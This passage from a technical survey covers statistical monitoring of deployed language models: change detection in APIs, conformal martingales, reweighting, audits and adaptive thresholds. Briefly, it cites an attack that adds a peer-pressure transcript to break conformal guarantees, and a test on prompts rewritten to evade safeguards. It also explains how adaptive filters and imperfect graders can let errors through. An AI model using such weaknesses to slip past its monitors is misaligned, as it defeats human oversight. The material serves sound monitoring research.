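| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
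| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither method could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. The rank test also needs a local copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude.

One of the services in the study dropped the space at the start of each response. This moved every character by one place, so the MMD test, which compared characters position by position, rejected in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test rejected in 21% of trials. The original rejections were correct, since the text did differ, but a missing space would not affect most scores.

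### Watching for near-ties

Repeating these tests every hour would be expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cuts the cost by using prompts for which two first tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal logits each have a probability of 50%, but a logit gap of 0.03 raises the probability of the higher-logit token to 95%. At temperature 1, the same gap would raise it to only 50.7%.

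To find such prompts, they send many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. An ideal server would always give the same answer, but rounding and varying server load make differences common. For each of five such prompts, they record the first token of 50 responses. Each later check samples only three more first tokens per prompt and compares their frequencies with the recorded ones.

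In a test on nine open models with small, deliberate alterations, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that requests for one Mistral model had begun going to another.

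The method could detect a single step of extra training with an AUROC of 0.87, so an alarm gives little idea of how much the responses have changed. It also checks only the first token of the answer to a tiny prompt, so it would miss a fault like the one in Claude Code that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

### Monitoring with a running bet

An analyst who runs a fresh 5% test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Conformal test martingales let the analyst check after every new batch while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

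The first ingredient is a p-value for each new score, based on its rank among all the scores so far. When the $n$-th score arrives, Vovk defines

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : S_i > S_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : S_i = S_n\}}{n},$$

where $\theta_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The new score counts as tied with itself, so a record high among 50 scores has a p-value of $\theta_n/50$, or 0.01 on average. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are uniformly distributed and independent of one another, a result that Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Vovk. Independence holds because knowing how the newest score ranks among the first $n$ gives no information about the order of the earlier ones.

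The second ingredient is a bet against uniformity. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $f(p_n)$ after each p-value, where $f$ is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. One such function is

$$f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}.$$

This bet wins if the p-value is below 0.25 and loses if it is above. A p-value of 1 halves the stake, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If the scores are exchangeable, the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the stake ever reaches $c$ is then at most $1/c$, so raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start are enough for an alarm, because they multiply the stake by 25.

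The choice of unit matters here as much as in a permutation test. If the analyst enters each response separately in the sequence, ten responses to one hard prompt can produce ten low p-values in a row and trigger an alarm although nothing has changed. The sequence should instead contain one number for the batch of responses to each prompt, such as their average score.

The analyst can adapt the bet to past p-values, but not to the responses themselves. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains why: under exchangeability, any fair stake that uses the full data must stay constant, so it can never build up evidence. According to *Testing exchangeability* (2021), the decision to stop must also depend only on the p-values for the stake to keep its safety property at that moment. Even if the analyst reads the responses and stops at will, the probability that the stake ever reaches $c$ is still at most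 $1/c$, because this bound covers the whole sequence.

A bet on low p-values also cannot detect falling scores, because they produce high p-values. One solution is to keep a histogram of past p-values and bet that the next one will follow the same distribution. Vovk tried this on records of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company, where the p-values tended to be high. The stake ended at 100.5, though the evidence against exchangeability appeared only after the 650th record.

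### Changes that come late

When the data are exchangeable, the stake in the bet above typically shrinks by about 18% per p-value, so after 100 batches without a change it is around $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If the system changes then, reaching 20 takes 14 p-values of 0.01 instead of two. When Vovk shuffled the handwritten digits, a more sophisticated bettor's stake fell from 1 to 0.014, whereas it had grown to $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ on the digits in their original order.

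The CUSUM procedure, an older method from industrial quality control, ignores these early losses. It raises an alarm when the stake has grown by a factor of $c$ since any earlier moment. The guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually occur, but on average the first one comes no sooner than the $c$-th observation. An analyst who can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 batches sets $c = 1{,}000$. Five consecutive p-values of 0.01 then raise an alarm wherever they occur in the sequence.

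A betting test can also miss a change because each new score joins the set that later scores are compared with. Suppose that after 100 batches, every new score is higher than all the old ones. The first new p-value is below 0.01, but by the 100th new batch the p-values range up to 0.5. If the test has not detected the change by then, it may never do so.

These methods raise an alarm for any departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts sepsis. If its patients become younger, their distribution shifts, but no alarm is necessary because younger patients are easier to predict and were well represented in the training data. The paper's method computes the p-values with weights that adjust for mild shifts like this one. A separate martingale tracks only the inputs. If only the weighted martingale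 raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, such as one caused by a new strain of bacteria.

For a language model, the weights would have to reflect how much more common each type of prompt had become, which is hard to estimate for free text. An early version of the paper also omitted an assumption necessary for the theory, which Prinster and colleagues have since added.

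Systems that keep learning while in use present another difficulty. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how far the assumption of exchangeable scores can be relied on when the monitored model produces those scores itself. If the model updates between scores, it can score the same response differently, so the sequence may fail the test even if the incoming data are exchangeable.

### Testing a single prompt

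Wang and colleagues' method, SConU, tests whether a new question is too unusual for the calibration set. It measures the model's uncertainty about each question by predictive entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers. The system then uses this uncertainty as the score in the ordinary conformal p-value and declines to answer if the p-value falls below a chosen level. In a stricter version, a calibration question counts towards the p-value only if its own answer set, calibrated on the other questions, contains the correct answer. This can only lower the p-value, so the system declines more often.

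A test of one prompt and a test of the whole sequence can easily disagree. At a level of 5%, SConU rejects up to one question in 20 even if all the questions are exchangeable, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of a change. If 27 questions in a row each had a p-value of 0.2, SConU would reject none of them, but the running bet would exceed 20.

Passing the test also does not restore the coverage guarantee for a question. Wang and colleagues describe the questions that pass as having guaranteed coverage, but the test shows only that their entropy is not unusually high. If a model is confidently wrong about a new subject, questions on that subject have low entropy and pass.

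### What a pass leaves open

A test that finds nothing may have too little power, as with the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. An analyst can find out what a test would miss by deliberately altering the data, for instance by mixing in responses from another model or at another temperature, and counting how often the test detects the change.

More data will not help if all of it comes from the same unrepresentative state. In the earlier example of sticky routing, the 19 calibration responses are exchangeable with one another, so no test on them alone should find a problem, but the threshold computed from them can still fail for a user in a different session. A test can compare sessions, days and accounts only if the calibration data include several of each.

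A test cannot cover responses that do not exist yet, such as those produced after the next update. Continuous monitoring shortens the delay before anyone notices a change, but there is no evidence of the change until some responses have arrived after it.

### Changes that affect coverage

Coverage depends only on the share of new scores that exceed the threshold. If an update halves every score below the threshold and leaves the others alone, a good test will detect the change, but coverage stays the same. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The size of a difference between texts is not a reliable guide to harm either. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between two versions' responses explained only 39% of the variation in the gap in their accuracy.

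The most direct check is to count how many new scores exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold's true miscoverage rate has risen from 10% to 15%. With one new response from each of 100 batches, a test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm if at least 16 scores exceed the threshold, which happens only 43% of the time. With 1,000 batches, a similar test almost always detects the change. If the guarantee is only that responses are typical, counting takes no human effort because the software already computes the scores. If the guarantee is that the answer set contains the correct answer, someone has to supply the correct answers for the new prompts.

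## Keeping a guarantee when exchangeability is in doubt

An analyst who doubts that old and new responses are exchangeable can still get a guarantee. The most dependable method requires newly labeled responses from the deployed system. Other methods rely instead on an assumption about what has changed, or guarantee only the average error rate over a long period.

### Labeling a random sample of live traffic

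An analyst can create exchangeability by drawing at random from traffic that is not itself exchangeable. Suppose a system answers 10,000 requests in a week. Afterward, the analyst draws 200 of them at random, without repeats, and has reviewers label them. The usual formula gives $\lceil 201 \times 0.9 \rceil = 181$, so the threshold is the 181st smallest of the 200 scores. A request picked at random from the other 9,800 is exchangeable with the labeled ones, since all 201 are random draws from the same list. Its score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 90%.

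*Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) develops this argument for survey samples. It treats the scores on the list as fixed numbers, so the only randomness comes from the draw, which the analyst controls. The guarantee holds even if responses became worse every day, users copied one another's prompts, and the provider replaced the model on Thursday, because every request had the same chance of selection whenever it arrived.

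The random draw also makes the result fairly precise. If no two scores are equal, the share of the other 9,800 requests that the threshold accepts has a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points across draws. For ordinary calibration data, a statement like this requires the i.i.d. assumption.

The 90% is an average over the week, though, so coverage could fall steadily from 97% on Monday to 83% on Sunday. An analyst who wants 90% on each day can draw 28 requests from every day's traffic and compute seven separate thresholds. Each threshold is the 27th smallest of that day's 28 scores, which gives coverage of about 93%. With samples this small, the thresholds are higher than 90% coverage requires, so they accept more than necessary.

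The audit's guarantee doesn't cover the following week, because no request from that week could have been in the sample. The audit is therefore most useful when the output can be held until the audit is done. If a model summarizes 10,000 documents overnight, a company can audit 200 summaries in the morning and release only those of the 10,000 that pass the threshold. In a live chat, users have already read the week's responses, and applying the threshold to the next week's responses requires the further assumption that the two weeks are alike.

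If the unit is a response batch, the analyst must draw whole batches. Suppose reviewers label 20 random conversations of ten responses each because entire conversations are easier to read. That gives 200 labeled responses but only 20 random draws. The batch formula gives a quantile level of $0.9 \times 21/20 = 0.945$, so the threshold is the 189th smallest score instead of the 181st. Wieczorek also outlines a simpler method, keeping one random response from each conversation, but this would leave only 20 scores and make coverage more variable. Isolated responses can't support a guarantee about a property of the whole conversation, such as its worst score, because reviewers have to read the whole conversation to find that score.

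Some requests can be given a higher chance of being sampled than others. An analyst worried about medical questions can make each one ten times as likely to be drawn, as long as each then counts one tenth as much when the threshold is calculated. Wieczorek proves that this keeps the coverage guarantee for draws with replacement. Draws without replacement are nearly the same when the sample is a small part of the list, and simulations in the paper support using the method for them too.

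Labeling can interfere with the guarantee if it changes the traffic. Suppose reviewers work during the week and block every account in which they find a harmful response. Those accounts' later requests never arrive, so the sample contains a larger share of high scores than the rest of the week's traffic, and the threshold is too loose. If reviewers instead tell users that an answer was wrong, and those users reply with harder questions, the remaining traffic becomes harder than the sample and coverage can fall below 90%. Drawing the sample after the week ends avoids both problems. Reviewers can then act immediately on what they find, since their actions affect only later weeks.

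### Reweighting old data for a new mix of prompts

In an audit with unequal chances, the analyst knows how to weight each score because they chose the chances. Weights can also correct an old calibration set for a new mix of prompts, but then the analyst has to find out how the mix has changed. The method is called weighted conformal prediction, and Wieczorek restates the 2019 result of Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues on which it rests. The weights come from the likelihood ratio

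$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

which says how much more common prompt $x$ is in deployment than in the calibration data. For a new prompt $x$, the score of calibration prompt $X_i$ gets the weight

$$\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and a placeholder score of infinity gets the remaining weight. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$.

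Suppose that 20 of 200 calibration prompts are hard, in line with their 10% share of past traffic, and that hard prompts now make up 40% of requests. The ratio is $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for a hard prompt and $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$ for an easy one. The 20 hard prompts then carry 40% of the calibration weight, which matches their share of current requests. The threshold becomes less precise because it now depends heavily on those 20 scores. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which falls here from 200 to 100.

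If the ratio is correct, coverage is at least 90% on average over the new mix. The result also requires that every kind of prompt in deployment could have appeared in the calibration data, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally. If coding questions could not have appeared there, for example, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Rare kinds of prompt also cause trouble. If hard prompts were 1% of the calibration source and are now half the traffic, each has a ratio of 50. With two hard prompts among 200, a new hard prompt puts 20% of the weight on infinity. The threshold is then infinite, and the method accepts everything.

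The other assumption is that responses and correct answers to any given prompt follow the same distribution as before. A model update violates it, and reweighting cannot help because the prompts have not changed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) demonstrates this with language models that face the same questions at calibration and test, but with a transcript of peers pressuring the model added by an attacker at test. The ratio is 1 for every question, so weighted and unweighted thresholds had identical coverage. Counting the transcript as part of the prompt would turn the attack into a change in the mix of prompts, but there would be no stable ratio to estimate because the attacker can change the transcript after seeing the defender's estimate.

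### Estimating the ratio for text

Nobody knows the probability of a prompt, so the analyst has to estimate the ratio. The standard way is to train a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and assigns a prompt an 80% probability of being new, the estimated ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

This works poorly when the two sets are easy to tell apart. A classifier that reports 98% instead of a true 99% is off by only one point, but the estimated ratio is 49 instead of 99. With text, such high probabilities are common, because even a difference in formatting can reveal which set a prompt came from. The coverage theorem assumes that the ratio is exact. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove upper and lower bounds on the error rate of a chosen threshold when the ratio is only an estimate. Their bounds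 depend on the error in the weights and on any change in the responses to a given prompt, both of which are usually unknown.

Lin and colleagues, whose tests across exam subjects appeared earlier as evidence of the problem, also propose a remedy. It needs no labels from the new source, only a collection of its prompts, and has four steps:

1. Convert every old and new prompt into a vector of 384 numbers with a small model that places texts of similar meaning close together.
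2. Train a classifier to separate the old vectors from the new ones, and turn its probabilities into estimated ratios $\hat w_i$ for the calibration prompts.
3. Give the placeholder at infinity the largest of these ratios, $\lambda = \max_i \hat w_i$, instead of the ratio of the new prompt.
4. Compute one weighted threshold and use it for all prompts from the new source.

The third step prevents a single unusual prompt from making the threshold infinite, but if the weights are very uneven, the largest ratio alone can still make it infinite. Lin and colleagues show that the placeholder's share of the total weight lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. At a 90% target, the threshold is therefore always finite if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is above 81 and always infinite if it is below 9.

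In their test on 272 pairs of subjects, median coverage improved for all 16 models, and far fewer pairs had coverage well below 90%. The answer sets grew modestly. Coverage rose most for the pairs where the ordinary method had done worst, which Lin and colleagues take as strong evidence that their method does more than enlarge every set. But a uniform increase in the threshold would produce a similar pattern, because a pair with 97% coverage has little room to improve. A comparison with uniformly enlarged sets of the same average size would distinguish the two explanations, but the main comparison was only with the ordinary method. The test also used only multiple-choice questions.

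Their theorem does not guarantee 90% either, because it subtracts a term for how much the calibration scores differ in distribution from the new score. This term is not zero even when the weights restore exactly the right mix of prompts. In the example with 40% hard prompts, it still includes the difference between each easy calibration prompt and a new prompt that may be hard.

The choice of vector also matters. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the trade-off. Using the full input introduces no bias but makes the ratio hard to estimate. A shorter summary makes estimation easier but may leave out something that affects the scores. One such summary is the model's own scores for the answer options, sorted by size. A question with six options gives six numbers, compared with 384 for the embedding.

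An analyst can also check proposed weights before relying on them, which is the aim of *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026). If the weights are right, the reweighted calibration set should match incoming traffic on features such as length or topic, so a mismatch shows that they are wrong. A match on the chosen features is weaker evidence that the weights are right, and the check cannot detect a change in how the model responds.

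### Bounding the loss of coverage

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about what has changed and proves a limit on how much the change can reduce coverage.

The limit uses the total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of calibration points followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new point and calibration point $i$ swapped. The analyst gives each calibration point a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the placeholder at infinity a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

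$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}.$$

If the data are exchangeable, swapping two points doesn't change the data's joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. An analyst who guards against drift that never happens therefore loses no coverage. In weighted conformal prediction, by contrast, wrong weights can invalidate the guarantee even when the data are exchangeable.

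Suppose there are 100 calibration points with equal weights of 1, and that 20 of them, collected under an older version of the software, have a distance of 0.3, while the rest have a distance of zero. The loss is at most

$$\frac{20 \times 0.3}{101} \approx 0.059,$$

so a 90% target still gives coverage of at least 84%. If the analyst had decided beforehand to give the 20 old points a weight of 0.1, the loss would be at most $0.6/83 \approx 0.007$. The weights must not depend on the scores, so an analyst cannot look for the points that fit badly and then reduce their influence.

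The same bound holds with distances between the sequences of scores instead of the full data. These distances are never larger than those for the full data, and are often much smaller, because a change in wording or topic may not change the scores. For batches of responses, the analyst can apply the bound to one number per batch and swap whole batches.

The distances are rarely known because they depend on the distribution of the new response, and the analyst has no data from it before deployment. If the score depends on the correct answer, the analyst cannot estimate the score's distribution from new prompts without labels. With enough labels, the analyst could calibrate on the new responses directly and would not need the bound. A score that requires no labels is easier to compare over time, but a test that finds no difference does not prove that the distance is small.

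Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningless when the distances are large, but argue that a rough idea of the kind of change is enough to choose sensible weights. If data points drift gradually, for example, recent ones deserve more weight than old ones. In one simulation with drift, giving each point 0.99 times the weight of the next one raised average coverage from 83.8% to 88.8% and made the prediction intervals about 15% wider. On Australian electricity data, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%. Both experiments used a simple regression model to predict numbers, so they provide little evidence of how fast scores drift in a language-model service.

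### How often to recalibrate

The bound also helps in choosing how many weeks of labels to use for recalibration. Suppose that responses are independent, reviewers label 200 random ones every week, and the score distribution moves by at most 0.02 in total variation distance from one week to the next. For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that a swap distance is at most twice the distance between the two points' own distributions. A threshold set from last week's labels can then lose at most about four percentage points of coverage this week. A threshold set from the last four weeks can lose up to ten, because the distribution may have moved further since the older labels were collected. But the four-week window has 800 labels instead of 200, which halves the chance variation in coverage from about 2.1 points to 1.1. A short window is therefore better when the system changes quickly,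 and a long one when the system is stable or the labeling budget is small.

After a sudden change, gradually declining weights reduce the influence of the old data slowly. If each labeled response has 0.99 times the weight of the next and the change happened $k$ labeled responses ago, the loss is at most $0.99^k$. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 responses and still five after 300. Discarding the old data is faster. When an alarm from one of the sequential tests described earlier triggers a recalibration, the analyst should start with responses that arrive after the alarm, because searching the old scores for the best place to start would make the weights depend on the scores. At a 90% target, the new threshold stays infinite until nine labeled responses have arrived, so the system needs another safeguard in the meantime, such as human review.

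Analysts don't need to wait for an alarm when they already know about a change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the user population, the retrieval source and the model version among the things that calibration may have to account for. An analyst who controls an update can rerun the calibration prompts on the new version before any user sees it. The maximum-threshold method that Doula and Mühlhäuser tested makes recalibration unnecessary when the system switches between settings on a known list.

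Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a score that no longer separates good responses from bad ones. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that most online methods adjust only the threshold and take the model as given. If the threshold has to keep rising to maintain coverage, the sets will eventually contain almost everything, and the analyst needs a better score or model.

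### Adjusting the threshold after every response

Adaptive conformal inference recalibrates continuously. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate $\alpha$ in the quantile formula with a working value $\alpha_t$, so the threshold at time $t$ is the quantile of the calibration scores at level $1-\alpha_t$. After each response they update

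$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and their choice of $\gamma = 0.005$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which loosens the threshold. A correct result raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which tightens it. Nine correct results cancel one error.

The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the threshold becomes infinite, no error can occur, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method rejects everything and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore never leaves the interval from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

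$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

and because the left side is bounded,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This argument requires no assumption about the data, so prompts may depend on earlier responses, users may adapt to the filter, and the provider may change the model at any time.

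The tradeoff is a much weaker guarantee. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right side is $181/T$, so the error rate over the first 1,000 responses could be as high as 28%. Over 10,000 responses it is at most 11.8%. The bound applies to the average from the first response onward, so it does not limit the error rate for any particular day, user or kind of prompt, and all the errors could fall on hard questions.

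Suppose an update makes every new score higher than every calibration score, and the analyst never refreshes the calibration set. The method makes 23 errors in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero. The method then accepts everything until $\alpha_t$ climbs back, makes another error, and repeats the cycle, with about nine acceptances for every rejection. The long-run error rate is 10%, as guaranteed, but whether the method accepts a response no longer depends on the response.

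A larger step size makes the method react faster and tightens the bound, but it also makes the threshold less stable. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the original method to adapt to changes in the size of the shift, and gives bounds for shorter periods.

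Even when nothing drifts, tight control of the average error rate requires moving the threshold away from its best value. Over 10,000 i.i.d. responses, keeping the threshold at that value gives 1,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With $\gamma = 0.05$, adaptive conformal inference always keeps the number of errors within 19 of 1,000. It can do this only by loosening the threshold after more errors than expected and tightening it after fewer.

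*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) works out how much of this loss is unavoidable. If the permitted gap between the average error rate and the target shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, an algorithm can stay within it on any data and, on i.i.d. data, match split conformal prediction up to a constant factor. The algorithm uses the ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the gap would otherwise become too large. Any stricter limit makes coverage on i.i.d. data worse. Steps that shrink over time also reduce the fluctuation, but Gui and colleagues show that the loss is still larger than necessary.

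### Where the feedback comes from

The update depends on checking after each response whether an error occurred. A filter that guarantees only that responses are typical can check this from its own scores, without labels or delay.

For such a filter, however, the adjustment can let bad responses through. Suppose a fault turns 30% of responses into gibberish with high scores. A fixed threshold would reject them, and the sudden rise in rejections would alert the analyst. The adaptive filter loosens its threshold until it rejects only 10% of responses, so at least two thirds of the gibberish gets through. An analyst who uses this method should therefore watch $\alpha_t$, since a steady fall means scores are getting worse.

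A factuality guarantee needs outside feedback about which responses are correct. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) describes a typical method, which samples several responses to a prompt and aims to keep at least one correct one. Its calibration score is the best verifier score among the correct responses, so computing it requires knowing which responses are correct. The method also assumes exchangeability, so it does not protect against drift, even though its thresholds adapt to the features of a prompt.

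If labels take a week to arrive and the system handles 10,000 requests a week, all 10,000 go through before the first error can change the threshold. Labeling only some requests also slows the adjustment. With labels on a random 5%, or 500 a week, it takes 20 weeks to collect the 10,000 labels for which the bound above is 1.8 points. The labeled requests must be chosen at random. If the only feedback comes from users who complain, almost every label is an error, and the method loosens the threshold until it accepts everything.

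*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tested a method designed for scarce labels by using it to monitor the safety of prompts. A small language model, trained only on ordinary prompts, sorted prompts into 14 categories. Its accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on versions rewritten to evade safeguards. The method received a label in about 5% of rounds, while adaptive conformal inference, the comparison, received one in every round. Coverage on the rewritten prompts stayed above the method's theoretical bound, though the method was less efficient on them than on ordinary prompts. This result is encouraging for monitors that classify prompts, but the experiment did not test the factuality of free text, where labels are harder to get.

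Labels can also be wrong, a problem that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies. Suppose a grader model replaces the human reviewers, and it misses a third of the real errors but never reports a false one. The update holds the reported error rate at 10%, so the true rate settles at 15%, and more feedback from the same grader will not correct it.
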